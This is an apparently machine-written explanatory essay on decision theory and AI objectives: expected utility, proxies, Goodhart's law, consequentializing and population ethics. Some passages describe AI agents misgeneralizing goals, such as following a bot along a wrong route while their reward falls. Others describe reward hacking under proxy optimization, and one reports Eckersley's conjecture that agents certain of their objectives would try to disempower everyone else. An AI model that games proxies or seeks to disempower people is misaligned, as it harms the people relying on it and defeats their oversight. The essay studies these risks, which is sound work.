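# When Optimizing a Perfectly Specified Objective Would Still Be Undesirable

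## What it means to specify an objective and to optimize it

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an objective is a function that assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. To optimize an objective is to search the available options for the one that scores highest. Companies route delivery trucks this way, and programmers train machine-learning models by searching for the settings with the smallest error. When the results disappoint, people usually blame a wrongly specified objective. A less settled question is whether optimizing can be a mistake even when the objective is perfectly specified, meaning that it matches what its owner would want on full reflection for every outcome the agent could bring about.

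The economist Tyler Cowen posed a case of this kind to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Bankman-Fried held that a follower of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham should be risk-neutral about social welfare, so that a gamble is worth the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Cowen then described a game with a 51 percent chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

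If value is the number of Earths, playing one round is worth an average of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths, against 1 for declining. Each further round raises the average by 2 percent, so an agent that maximizes the average never stops, although the chance that anything survives ten rounds is about 1 in 840. Cowen (2024) reprinted the exchange in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, next to a remark by Judge Lewis Kaplan, who described Bankman-Fried as someone willing to bet all life on Earth on a coin toss.

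Someone who recoils from the game can blame either the objective or the way it is optimized. Perhaps counting Earths is the wrong objective. Bankman-Fried's first reply, which the forum post *fermi paradox and the st petersburg paradox* quotes, raised the first possibility. He asked whether the two Earths were in universes that do not interact, because otherwise people might have colonized the second one anyway, and a copy would not double the value. Alternatively, the count may be fine, and the mistake may be maximizing its average regardless of the risk.

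### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything that matters to the chooser. Strictly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) points out, this means describing the whole world, though in practice people leave out whatever the decision will not change. Few options lead to one outcome for certain, so choosing an option amounts to choosing a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one.

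Utility is the number that a function of this kind assigns to an outcome. The expected utility of a lottery L is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes, p₁ to pₙ their probabilities and u the utility function. A maximizer is an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility. When there are no objective probabilities, the agent has to use its own degrees of belief. For example, a cook deciding whether to crack another egg into an omelet weights the utility of a ruined omelet by how likely she thinks it is that the egg is rotten.

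The formula multiplies and adds utilities, so the distances between them matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to measure those distances, using three holidays as an example. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. You can find how far Bangkok is above Amsterdam by imagining a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusting the chance of Cardiff until you like the lottery exactly as much as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4, and the utilities still represent the same preferences.

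### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The holiday example takes for granted that you value lotteries by their averages. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what that assumption amounts to. They began with an agent's preferences between lotteries and set four conditions, or axioms, on them:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
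- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B stands between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it keeps that ranking when a lottery gives the same chance of each and the remaining probability goes to the same third thing.

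An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries in the same order as the agent does. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

It does not follow that anyone ought to have such preferences, and each axiom has its critics. It is doubtful that a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, as completeness requires. A well-known defense of transitivity is the money pump, in which someone trades A for B and B for C, then pays to get back to A, and so ends up where she began with less money. But philosophers such as Larry Temkin reply that different features may matter in different comparisons. Against continuity, many people think that no chance of death, however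 small, is worth taking for $10, though the same people would cross a street, at some small risk, to pick up a $10 bill.

Sensible people violate independence. Maurice Allais, a French economist, found the pattern in the 1950s. Someone will draw one of a hundred tickets. You can have $2,400 whatever happens, or a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure money. When they are then offered a choice between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33 of those same tickets, with nothing on the rest, many choose the $2,500. The two choices differ only in what the other 66 tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option you take, so under independence they should make no difference. If the outcomes are just sums of money, no utility function has expected values that reproduce both preferences.

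Some writers on AI safety try to avoid the question of what is rational by predicting that training will eliminate agents that accept sure losses, so any sufficiently optimized agent will behave as a maximizer. Tarsney (2025) is skeptical of this argument, though he assumes that agents are maximizers for his proofs in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

The theorem also does not establish that utility measures goodness. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, attributes this confusion to the word "utility", which economists use both for a person's wellbeing and for whatever number represents her preferences. Suppose the goodness of a day is the number of hours you spend on philosophy. If utility measured goodness, one hour for sure would be as good as an even chance of two hours or none. Broome finds that implausible because the risk may itself be bad for you. If it is, your utility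 rises with goodness at a decreasing rate. Kenneth Arrow had made a related point in 1951. If you square all the utilities, you can describe the same behavior as maximizing the expected square root of the new numbers, so preferences alone do not establish either scale as the true measure of value.

John Harsanyi, another economist, took the opposite view, that these utilities express how much importance people attach to their goals. Broome thinks Harsanyi was relying on the ordinary meaning of the word "utility", but adds that Harsanyi's other work contains a much better argument for the same conclusion. The dispute continues in *Welfare vs. Utility* (2025), where the economist Franz Dietrich argues that natural working assumptions lead to a measure of welfare different from von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

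### A weaker and a stronger sense of "perfectly specified"

Cowen's game offers the player a toss of a slightly weighted coin. Winning leaves two Earths, losing leaves none, and declining to play leaves one. Here are two objectives for the game.

| | No Earth | One Earth | Two Earths | Expected utility of playing once | Utility of declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First objective | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.02 | 1 |
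| Second objective | 0 | 10 | 11 | 5.61 | 10 |

Under both objectives, two Earths are better than one and one is better than none, so you could never learn which objective the owner has by asking her which of two certain outcomes is better, however many times you asked. But a maximizer with the first objective plays, while one with the second declines.

"Perfectly specified" can mean two things. In the weaker sense, the objective ranks all outcomes in the order its owner would endorse on full reflection. In the stronger sense, its expected values also rank all lotteries over those outcomes in the order she would endorse.

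The same gap appears in reward learning, where an algorithm infers an objective from human behavior or judgments. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked what unlimited data of different kinds could reveal. Error-free comparisons between whole courses of events only rank them, which is not enough to determine the best policy when chance affects the results. Comparisons between lotteries over courses of events determine the total reward up to its scale and zero point. Mistakes can also help, because if people confuse two options more often the closer they are in value, and do so according to a known formula, the error rates reveal how far apart the values are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors.

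An agent whose objective is perfect only in the weaker sense can maximize the objective's expected value and still take gambles that the owner abhors. If the objective is perfect in the stronger sense and the probabilities are right, this cannot happen, because the option with the highest expected utility is the one the owner ranks first. But the stronger sense presupposes that the owner's considered preferences obey the axioms. If she thinks the matter through and keeps Allais's pattern of choices, and only the money matters to her, no objective can be perfect for her in this sense.

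Measuring goodness exactly would not be enough either. Suppose that two Earths really are twice as good as one, and that the owner is risk-averse about goodness. Then the values 0, 1 and 2 correctly measure how good the outcomes are, but they are still a bad guide to whether she should play.

A decision in the game can go wrong in five ways. The agent may misrank outcomes that are certain, as it would if a second Earth is in fact no improvement. It may rank those correctly but misrank the lotteries. It may have false beliefs, for instance if the real chance of survival is 40 percent. It may use the wrong decision rule. Some philosophers would keep the utilities but replace the plain average with a formula that gives extra weight to the worse results. Finally, the agent may rightly decide to decline but press the wrong button. A perfect ranking of certain outcomes rules out only the first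 error. An objective that is perfect in the stronger sense also settles the ranking of lotteries, and with it the case for using the average, but it doesn't prevent false beliefs or pressing the wrong button.

### Proxies, and agents that learn a different goal

Most objectives used in practice are proxies, which stand in for the correct objective but differ from it somewhere. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) gives the example of a social media advertiser who targets ads to maximize user engagement, which may not be what is best for society. Misspecification is any difference between the objective an agent receives and the correct one. A designer can omit a value or, as Laufer and colleagues note, include it wrongly, either as part of the objective or as a constraint on the permitted options. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure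 that has tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once people make the measure their target.

A trained system can also learn the wrong goal even when its objective is specified correctly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the correct order. During training, another bot always took the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced that bot with one that took a wrong route, the agent followed that one too, steering skillfully around the obstacles while accumulating negative reward that it could observe the whole time.

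In another of their experiments, an agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no points but protected it from monsters. The agent trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, did not have this fault.

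*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise stresses that this failure, called goal misgeneralization, can occur even when people specify the goal perfectly. But it is not evidence that optimizing the correct objective is a mistake, because an agent that misgeneralizes is pursuing a different objective. The agent among the spheres, for example, was pursuing "follow the other bot".

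Such an agent can still pursue its objective more or less hard. Maximizing means always taking the option with the highest expected utility. Satisficing means accepting an option that reaches a set threshold, without looking for the best one. Mild optimization means using any method that deliberately limits how hard the agent pursues the objective, such as picking at random from the better actions among those people ordinarily take.

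## The argument that every bad optimum is a misspecified objective

Satisficing and mild optimization both deliberately leave part of the objective unachieved. A skeptic will ask what anyone gains from that if the objective is correct. Suppose an agent takes the highest-scoring option, x, and you say it should have taken another option, y. A correct objective gives the better option the higher score, so if y were better, it would have scored above x. If x was the wrong option to take, then the objective must be incorrect.

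The skeptic can accept that the best available option is sometimes awful. Amputating a crushed leg, for example, may be the best a surgeon can do, but the result is still awful.

Ordinary experience supports the argument. When a trucking company finds that its cheapest routes exhaust the drivers, it adds the drivers' hours to the costs and searches again, rather than picking slightly more expensive routes at random. The same fix works for Cowen's game, because a maximizer declines to play once the objective gives a second Earth little extra value.

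### The six premises

The contradiction follows only if six assumptions are true. A city council that gives an agent control of its bus timetable would be relying on all of them.

1. One function can state everything that matters. The council cares about waiting times, costs and villages that have one bus a day, and a single number has to weigh these against each other.
2. The function is right wherever the search can reach. That includes timetables no city has ever run, such as one that closes all but two of the stops.
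3. The agent's beliefs are right. If it overestimates how many people will walk a mile to a stop, it may choose a bad timetable however well the council has stated its aims.
4. Averaging over chances is the right way to weigh gambles. One timetable might save everybody a minute a day but carry a small chance of stranding thousands of people in a snowstorm, and the average has to settle whether that is acceptable.
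5. Nobody responds to how the agent chooses. A taxi firm that knows the agent always cuts the emptiest route could offer free rides along one route until the agent cuts it.
6. A best option exists and costs nothing to find. A winter timetable is useless if the search for it lasts until spring. Sometimes there is no best option at all: if a genie offers you as many dollars as whatever number you name, you could always have named a higher one.

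If an objective is perfect in the stronger sense, one function is enough, that function is right everywhere, and averaging is the right way to weigh gambles. The agent may still have false beliefs or too little computing time to complete the search, and other people may still react to its methods. The skeptic can reply that these faults lie in the rest of the problem, and that an agent with an accurate picture of passengers, taxi firms and its own computing time would choose well. Often it would, but if the faults can lie outside the objective, a bad result no longer proves that anyone got the objective wrong.

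### When a nearly correct objective is good enough

Nobody is likely to get an objective exactly right, so the argument would be of little use if a small error could ruin the result. A short derivation shows that small errors do little harm if one demanding condition holds.

A policy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation. Let V(π) be the expected utility of a policy π under the correct objective, and G(π) its expected utility under the objective that the agent receives. Suppose that V and G differ by at most ε for every policy. Call the truly best policy π*, and call the policy that maximizes G, which the agent picks, π′. Then

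V(π′) ≥ G(π′) − ε ≥ G(π*) − ε ≥ V(π*) − 2ε

The first and last steps hold because V and G are close, and the middle step holds because the agent picked the policy with the highest G. So maximizing the slightly wrong objective loses at most 2ε. The loss can be that large. Suppose the best policy is worth 10, another is worth 8, and both score 9 on G. Each score is off by 1, so ε is 1, but the agent may take the worse policy and lose 2. An agent that settles for a policy within δ of the top score loses at most 2ε + δ. If ε is zero, G equals V for every policy, so even a quantilizer can do no better than a maximizer.

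Small errors can add up to a large ε. In reinforcement learning, an agent collects reward step by step, and later steps usually count for less. If the reward is off by at most 0.01 at each step, and each step counts 99 percent as much as the one before, the total can be off by ε = 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, and the agent can lose 2.

The bound compares the result with the best possible one. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that such comparisons cannot separate a merely imperfect outcome from a harmful one. They would also compare the result with what happens if nobody deploys the agent. If the best policy is worth 100, having no agent is worth 95 and ε is 10, the agent may leave you with 80. You can be sure of a benefit only if 2ε is smaller than the 5 that a perfect agent could add. To measure how catastrophic a loss is, Marklund and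 colleagues add another reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences.

### Why the objective has to be close for every policy

The derivation involves only two policies, the one the agent picks and the best one. The bound holds as long as the given objective does not overrate the first or underrate the second by more than ε. The agent picks the policy with the highest score, and a policy can score highest because it is good or because the objective overrates it. If you knew beforehand which policy the agent would pick, you could check that one. Without knowing, you have to limit the error for every policy to be safe.

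An objective with a small average error can still be disastrous to maximize. It might rate 999 of 1,000 policies exactly right, at values between 0 and 10, but rate the last one at 11 when its true value is −90. The average error would be only about 0.1. A random choice would select the bad policy one time in a thousand, but a maximizer would select it every time. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives the corresponding condition for a trained model's outputs, which is that maximizing a proxy can go wrong if even one bad output scores above the truly best one.

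Checking the objective against good behavior can miss the problem too, because a reward can be almost perfect along an expert's paths and still mislead an agent that is free to leave them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) compared several reward functions with the true one in PointMaze, a simulated maze, using a distance that is zero for equivalent rewards. On data from an expert already pursuing the true reward, a function called Mirage was only 0.00005 away from the truth, while one fitted by regression was 0.034 away. Yet agents trained on Mirage earned an average true reward of −30.4 per episode, against −5.5 with the regression reward and −5.2 with the true one. On data that mixed the expert's behavior with random movement, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397, while the regression reward's was 0.026.

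Searching harder makes this worse. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), the chosen answer's proxy reward is at least as high as an ordinary answer's with probability n/(n + 1), which is 99 percent when n is 99. But when the proxy's error is small only on average, the loss in true reward can grow roughly as the square root of n, so going from 4 answers to 400 could make the loss ten times as large.

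Other kinds of closeness between the proxy and the true reward guarantee improvement only within limits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes that the two have correlation r under some reference policy. The guaranteed improvement over that policy is r times the proxy reward of the new policy, minus √(1 − r²) times a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the reference. Even when r is 0.9, √(1 − r²) is about 0.44, so improvement is not guaranteed if the policy moves far enough without a large enough gain in proxy reward.

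A commenter on the forum post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* doubts that we should assume the proxy is close to the true objective. When the British paid a reward for dead snakes, people started farming snakes, and the payments no longer even roughly tracked what the British wanted. This is extremal Goodhart, where a proxy fits ordinary cases but fails in extreme ones. The 2ε bound still holds for the snake reward, but ε is so large that the bound is uninformative.

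### Building each objection into the objective

When a critic points to a bad optimum, the skeptic usually replies by adding whatever the critic cares about to the objective. The new objective might penalize effort if the search took too long, or side effects if a robot knocked over a vase on its way to the kitchen. These repairs are reasonable but harder than they look. An agent penalized for search effort has to work out how long to search, which also takes effort. A penalty for side effects has to be the right size for vases and for everything else the robot could disturb.

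The skeptic can easily account for risk if the owner's preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because the utilities can reflect her caution, as in Cowen's game. Allais's pattern of choices is harder to accommodate, but the skeptic can describe the outcomes in more detail than sums of money. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is arguably worse than winning nothing when there was no certain money to turn down. If the first outcome is disappointing enough, both of the usual choices maximize expected utility. But the skeptic could also explain the opposite choices this way, by inventing a suitable thrill or disappointment.

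Consent raises a different problem. Suppose a builder adds a porch to your house while you are away, without asking, and you turn out to love it. An objective that includes a penalty for acting without consent would explain why that was wrong. But many people think you should not override one person's consent even to stop two other people from doing the same thing to somebody else. An objective that only counts violations would favor committing the one to prevent the two.

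### Writing moral views as maximizing

Philosophers have a general method for building such objections into an objective. Consequentialism holds that an act is right if and only if no available act has a better outcome. To consequentialize another moral view is to find a ranking of outcomes under which consequentialism gives the same verdicts as that view. Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's recipe, which is to count the features of an act that the view treats as relevant among the act's consequences. If breaking promises is wrong, then "a promise has been broken" becomes a bad consequence. Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* that any plausible moral view can be consequentialized.

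In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, but many people think that Abe should keep his word. A consequentialist can agree by ranking outcomes from Abe's point of view. If his own broken promise counts as −3 and anyone else's as −1, keeping his promise gives −2 and breaking it gives −3. In Bert's ranking, Bert's own broken promise would count as −3 instead.

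Brown thinks the method has limits. He tries to define consequentialism as generously as he can, as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds on which the right options in every choice are the highest ranked. He proves that a moral view fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions.

Agent neutrality means that the same worlds are right to choose, no matter who is choosing. The common view about Abe violates it. Brown thinks that letting the ranking vary from person to person does not help, because many different rankings then produce the same verdicts. The verdicts never determine how a world where Abe chooses compares with one where Bert chooses, so there is no longer a single thing that everyone ought to maximize.

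Brown also requires that every choice include at least one morally right option. Some moral views fail this requirement because they forbid ever violating anyone's rights, so a person who cannot avoid violating someone's rights has no right option. Dreier considers views with such dilemmas implausible anyway, and Brown agrees that the dilemmas are implausible.

Brown's remaining condition, dominance, matters most to anyone looking for an alternative to maximizing. It requires that if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is not right in any other choice that includes x. Brown tests this condition on a satisficing rule that permits any outcome with at least 80 percent of the wellbeing of the best one available.

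| Wellbeing in the available outcomes | Threshold | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120, 100 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100, 80 |

In the first choice, the outcome with 100 is right and the one with 80 is wrong, but in the second choice both are right. No fixed ranking can put 100 both above 80 and equal to it, so this kind of satisficing cannot be redescribed as maximizing unless the value of an outcome may depend on what else was available.

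### Whether the argument is empty

Brown's work also helps explain why the skeptic's argument sounds irrefutable. If "the good" means whatever people ought to maximize, then anyone who denies that people ought to maximize the good contradicts herself. Brown advises opponents of consequentialism to deny instead that there is any such thing as the good in this sense. A critic of optimization can likewise deny that there is any function that it would always be right to maximize, rather than call an objective correct and then refuse to maximize it.

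But if "correct objective" means only "whatever it would be good to maximize", no bad result could count against the skeptic, because every bad result would show, by definition, that the objective was not the correct one. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, finds the same difficulty in the debate about morality. Portmore recommends consequentializing because the idea that we are always allowed to bring about the best outcome is attractive. Dreier holds that a moral view and its consequentialist version are the same view in two notations. Schroeder objects that Portmore and Dreier cannot both be right. If "good" just means "worthy of choice", the attractive idea is true by definition and gives nobody a reason to prefer one view to another.

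Brown has a partial defense. Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for a substance they believed things release when they burn. "The substance released by burning is released by burning" is false, even though it sounds like a tautology, because there is no such substance. Likewise, "the thing that we ought to maximize ought to be maximized" is true only if there is exactly one such thing. So even on the reading with the least content, the skeptic is claiming that a suitable function exists, and someone who accepts the 80 percent rule has a reason to deny that.

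That position is much weaker than the one the skeptic began with, and it no longer gives the council any reason to let an agent maximize the objective the council has actually written. We can test the skeptic's position by asking her to state the objective before she sees the result. If she says in advance that the timetable needs a term for villages, and the search then produces a good timetable, she has explained something. She can always avoid being wrong by naming the missing term after each failure, but the next timetable may be just as bad.

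Even when an objective could include a concern, there may be good reason to keep the concern separate. Schroeder takes from Robert Nozick the example of a view on which people should maximize happiness but must never use human beings for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and you can trade some of one person's for more of another's, whereas the prohibition only divides acts into permitted and forbidden. A single ranking can combine them by placing every forbidden act below every permitted one, but it doesn't show why an act is wrong. A doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes may do more good than a doctor who obeys, and still act wrongly. In the combined ranking, her act can rank next to giving slightly too little to charity, which is wrong for a quite different reason.

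People may also fail to add a value to an objective even when they agree it is missing. Health economists compare treatments using disability-adjusted life years, which measure the healthy life that people lose to illness and early death. In 1996 Christopher Murray proposed adjusting the measure for ethical values only where there was a considered consensus. He cited much evidence that most people care how health is distributed, but found the evidence too conflicting and left distribution out. Schroeder thinks such defaults have probably made officials' decisions relatively insensitive to distribution, although economists know how to include it.

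### Russell's objection to fixed objectives

In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) faults the practice of building AI systems to optimize a fixed objective that they treat as known. He expects this approach to become untenable in the real world because objectives are so difficult to specify completely and correctly. He wants machines to be uncertain about the true objective and to learn about it from what people do.

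Russell and the skeptic agree that maximizing the correct objective would be fine, but they disagree about what to do when nobody has it. The skeptic tells the designer to write a better objective, while Russell expects the next version to contain mistakes too and wants the machine to allow for them.

Uncertainty about the objective can change what a machine does when the machine can still learn something. Suppose a robot renovating a house must decide whether to demolish an old wall. It assigns an 80 percent probability to the owner being glad to lose the wall, which would make demolition worth 10 to her, and a 20 percent probability to her treasuring it, which would make demolition worth −30. Leaving the wall alone is worth 0. If the robot cannot find out more, demolition is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so it knocks down the wall. The uncertainty makes no difference in this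 case, because a robot with the fixed objective "demolition is worth 2" would do the same.

Now suppose the robot can ask her first, which lowers the value of the outcome by 1. Asking first has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, so the robot asks. A robot that was certain she wanted the wall gone would expect 10 from starting at once and 9 from asking first, so it would never ask.

A skeptic may answer that Russell's robot is still a maximizer, and that it maximizes the right thing, the owner's real preferences. That is true, so Russell's proposal does not support objections to maximizing as such. The proposal also assumes that the owner has definite preferences to learn. Marklund and colleagues similarly assume that a designer could write down her own preferences with enough time, and is uncertain about them only because she has not done so. The robot's behavior also still depends on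 its beliefs. If it assigns zero probability to the owner treasuring the wall, it will knock the wall down without asking.

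## Whether one function can state everything that matters

Russell's robot asks about the wall because the owner can tell it what she wants. But she might think about the wall for weeks, know exactly how the house would look either way, and still be unable to rank the two options. If there is no fact about which is better for her, no objective can include that fact. The skeptic's first premise, that one function can state everything that matters, would be false for her.

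### Two careers and a small improvement

The best-known argument that two options can fail to be equally good even when neither is better uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes. Suppose you could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinetist, and neither career seems better. If they were equally good, any small improvement to one, such as an extra $500 a year from the law firm, would make it the better choice. But most people who cannot decide between the careers would still be undecided after hearing about the $500. So neither career is better, and they are not equally good either.

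Numbers cannot represent this kind of indecision, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If law and music get different scores, the function ranks one above the other. If they get the same score, adding $500 to one makes it rank higher. Someone who is undecided in this way violates the completeness axiom.

One reply is that one career is better for you, or they are exactly equal, but you don't know enough to tell. Another reply appeals to vagueness. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the example does not distinguish careers that are truly incomparable from careers for which "better than" has no definite answer. Just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, perhaps nothing settles whether law is better than music.

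Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but thinks they are still comparable, and calls them "on a par". Her argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. It uses an imagined series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang thinks that one small step back along the series cannot make the next sculptor incomparable with Mozart, so Michelangelo must be comparable with him too. This is not entirely convincing, because similar reasoning, that losing one hair cannot make someone bald, would prove that nobody is bald.

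Suppose you can't tell which of two careers is better. The skeptic's premise that a correct function exists is true only if you are ignorant of which is better, since the function could then exist even if nobody could find it. If "better" is vague, many functions fit your values and nothing makes any one of them correct. If the careers are on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good, every function misdescribes them.

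### An option that nothing beats

You can choose well without a complete ranking of your options. The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. In his example, terrorists threaten to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, killing nobody, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf can prevent only one of these attacks. He may reason as well as anyone could and still be unable to rank the two rescues, even as equally good. Both rescues are then maximal but not optimal. Ashraf can reasonably choose either one, but he would be wrong to do nothing.

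Sen regards Ashraf's incomplete ranking as the conclusion of his reasoning. Sen (1997) also stresses, in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, that in other cases people have to act before they have finished reasoning. In the old story, Buridan's ass starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better. One of them probably was better, but eating either would have been better than starving.

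Choosing between options you cannot rank can leave you worse off over time. Suppose you choose a musical career, switch to a legal career that you cannot rank against it, then switch again to a musical career slightly worse than the first. You never moved to something worse than what you had just left, but you are now worse off than when you started, and you would pay to go back. Broome suggests that when you turned down the better musical career for law, you also turned down every worse one. You can change your mind, but then you have to disown the earlier choice. An agent could similarly refuse any option worse than one it has already rejected. It would have to remember its choices, but it would not need to score the careers.

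An incomplete ranking can also be enough to decide between gambles. Suppose a coin toss will decide your career. Under one plan, heads makes you a lawyer and tails a musician, with a $500 bonus either way. Under the other, the careers are swapped and there is no bonus. However the coin lands, you cannot rank the two plans' outcomes. But the philosopher Caspar Hare argues that you should take the plan with the bonus, because both plans offer the same chances of the same careers and only one adds money. For the same reason, that plan comes out ahead whatever scores you might give the careers.

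### What a forced ranking adds

Suppose law scores 8 for security and 4 for fulfillment, while music scores 4 and 8. To combine these into one number, a programmer has to choose a weight w for security and give fulfillment the rest:

law = 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

music = 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

If w is 0.6, law scores 6.4 and music 5.6. A maximizer would pick law for you, and would still pick it if law's security fell from 8 to 7, because law would then score 5.8. Nothing in your values supports that trade, which comes entirely from setting w to 0.6.

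The weight may do little harm in a single decision, since either career was a reasonable choice. But a maximizer applies the same weight every time. If a career service set w at 0.51 and advised a million equally undecided people, it would recommend law school to every one of them.

For some values, setting an exchange rate between them and other goods may itself be a loss. Raz imagines someone offering you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. He thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes people capable of companionship, and that it is different from ranking companionship higher. On his view, someone who names a price may have a good life, but not that kind of relationship. Chang objects that whether two goods are comparable would then depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

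### An impossibility theorem about populations

Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that the problem is especially serious for systems whose decisions affect who will exist and how well they will live. A program that allocates doctors' time, for example, has to trade some people's length of life against other people's quality of life and fertility. Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of conditions, although each condition looks obviously right. Eckersley gives a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius with four conditions, all of which assume that other things are equal:

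- Quality: there is some population, all of whose members have the same very high welfare, that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare, however large.
- Dominance addition: it does not make things worse to improve everyone's life and add more people whose lives are worth living.
- Inequality aversion: take a well-off group and two lower levels of welfare. If enough other people live at the lowest level, it would be at least as good for everyone to live at the middle level.
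- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.

To see the conflict, suppose that ten million people with welfare 100 are enough for the quality condition, that a welfare of 3 counts as very low, and that 990 million is "enough other people" for inequality aversion.

| World | Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
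|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million people at 100 | 1 billion | 100 |
| 2 | 10 million people at 101 and 990 million at 1 | 2 billion | 2 |
| 3 | 1 billion people at 2 | 2 billion | 2 |
| 4 | 1 billion people at 3 | 3 billion | 3 |

World 2 is at least as good as World 1 by dominance addition. World 3 is at least as good as World 2 by inequality aversion, and World 4 is better than World 3 by egalitarian dominance. So World 4 must be better than World 1. But by the quality condition, World 1 is at least as good as World 4. An objective V that met all four conditions would need

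V(1) ≥ V(4) > V(3) ≥ V(2) ≥ V(1)

and V(1) would have to be greater than itself.

Familiar objectives avoid the contradiction by violating one of the conditions. If you maximize total welfare, World 4 comes first, which violates the quality condition and is what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. If you maximize average welfare, World 1 comes first, which violates dominance addition. Average welfare falls from 100 in World 1 to 2 in World 2, even though the original people are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living.

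Eckersley considers several responses. A designer could mix total and average welfare, but a mixture that looks sensible today might give the average almost no weight once technology allows a much larger population. The system could learn its objective from people's judgments, but people who compare the worlds two at a time may well make the same four judgments. Or the designer could drop a condition, as the philosopher Michael Huemer does when he accepts the repugnant conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a high-stakes system while people disagree so much about which condition to drop.

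He concludes that such systems should have uncertain objectives. One kind leaves at least two of the four comparisons open. If only the comparison between World 1 and World 4 were open, the other three would still imply that World 4 is better. Another kind gives a probability that one world is better than another. Since every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, the probabilities of breaking each must add up to at least 1, so at least one condition has at least a 25 percent chance of being broken. A system of this kind could act when one option is more likely to be best than any other by a set margin, and ask people otherwise.

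Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower everyone else, while uncertain agents will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. He does not prove either claim.

Averaging the candidate objectives, weighted by their probabilities, would turn the uncertain objective back into an ordinary one, but it requires a common unit. For example, we would need to know how many points of total welfare equal one point of average welfare. Eckersley's probabilities don't provide this, because they measure how likely one world is to be better than another, not how much better it is.

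The theorem does not rule out a perfectly specified objective. Someone who, after full reflection, gives up the quality condition could have an objective that ranks World 4 first. The premise that an objective can be perfectly specified is false only for people who would still make all four judgments after thinking them through, or who would never settle which one to abandon. For everyone else, Eckersley has given a reason not to install any particular objective yet.

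### A robot that learns from forced choices

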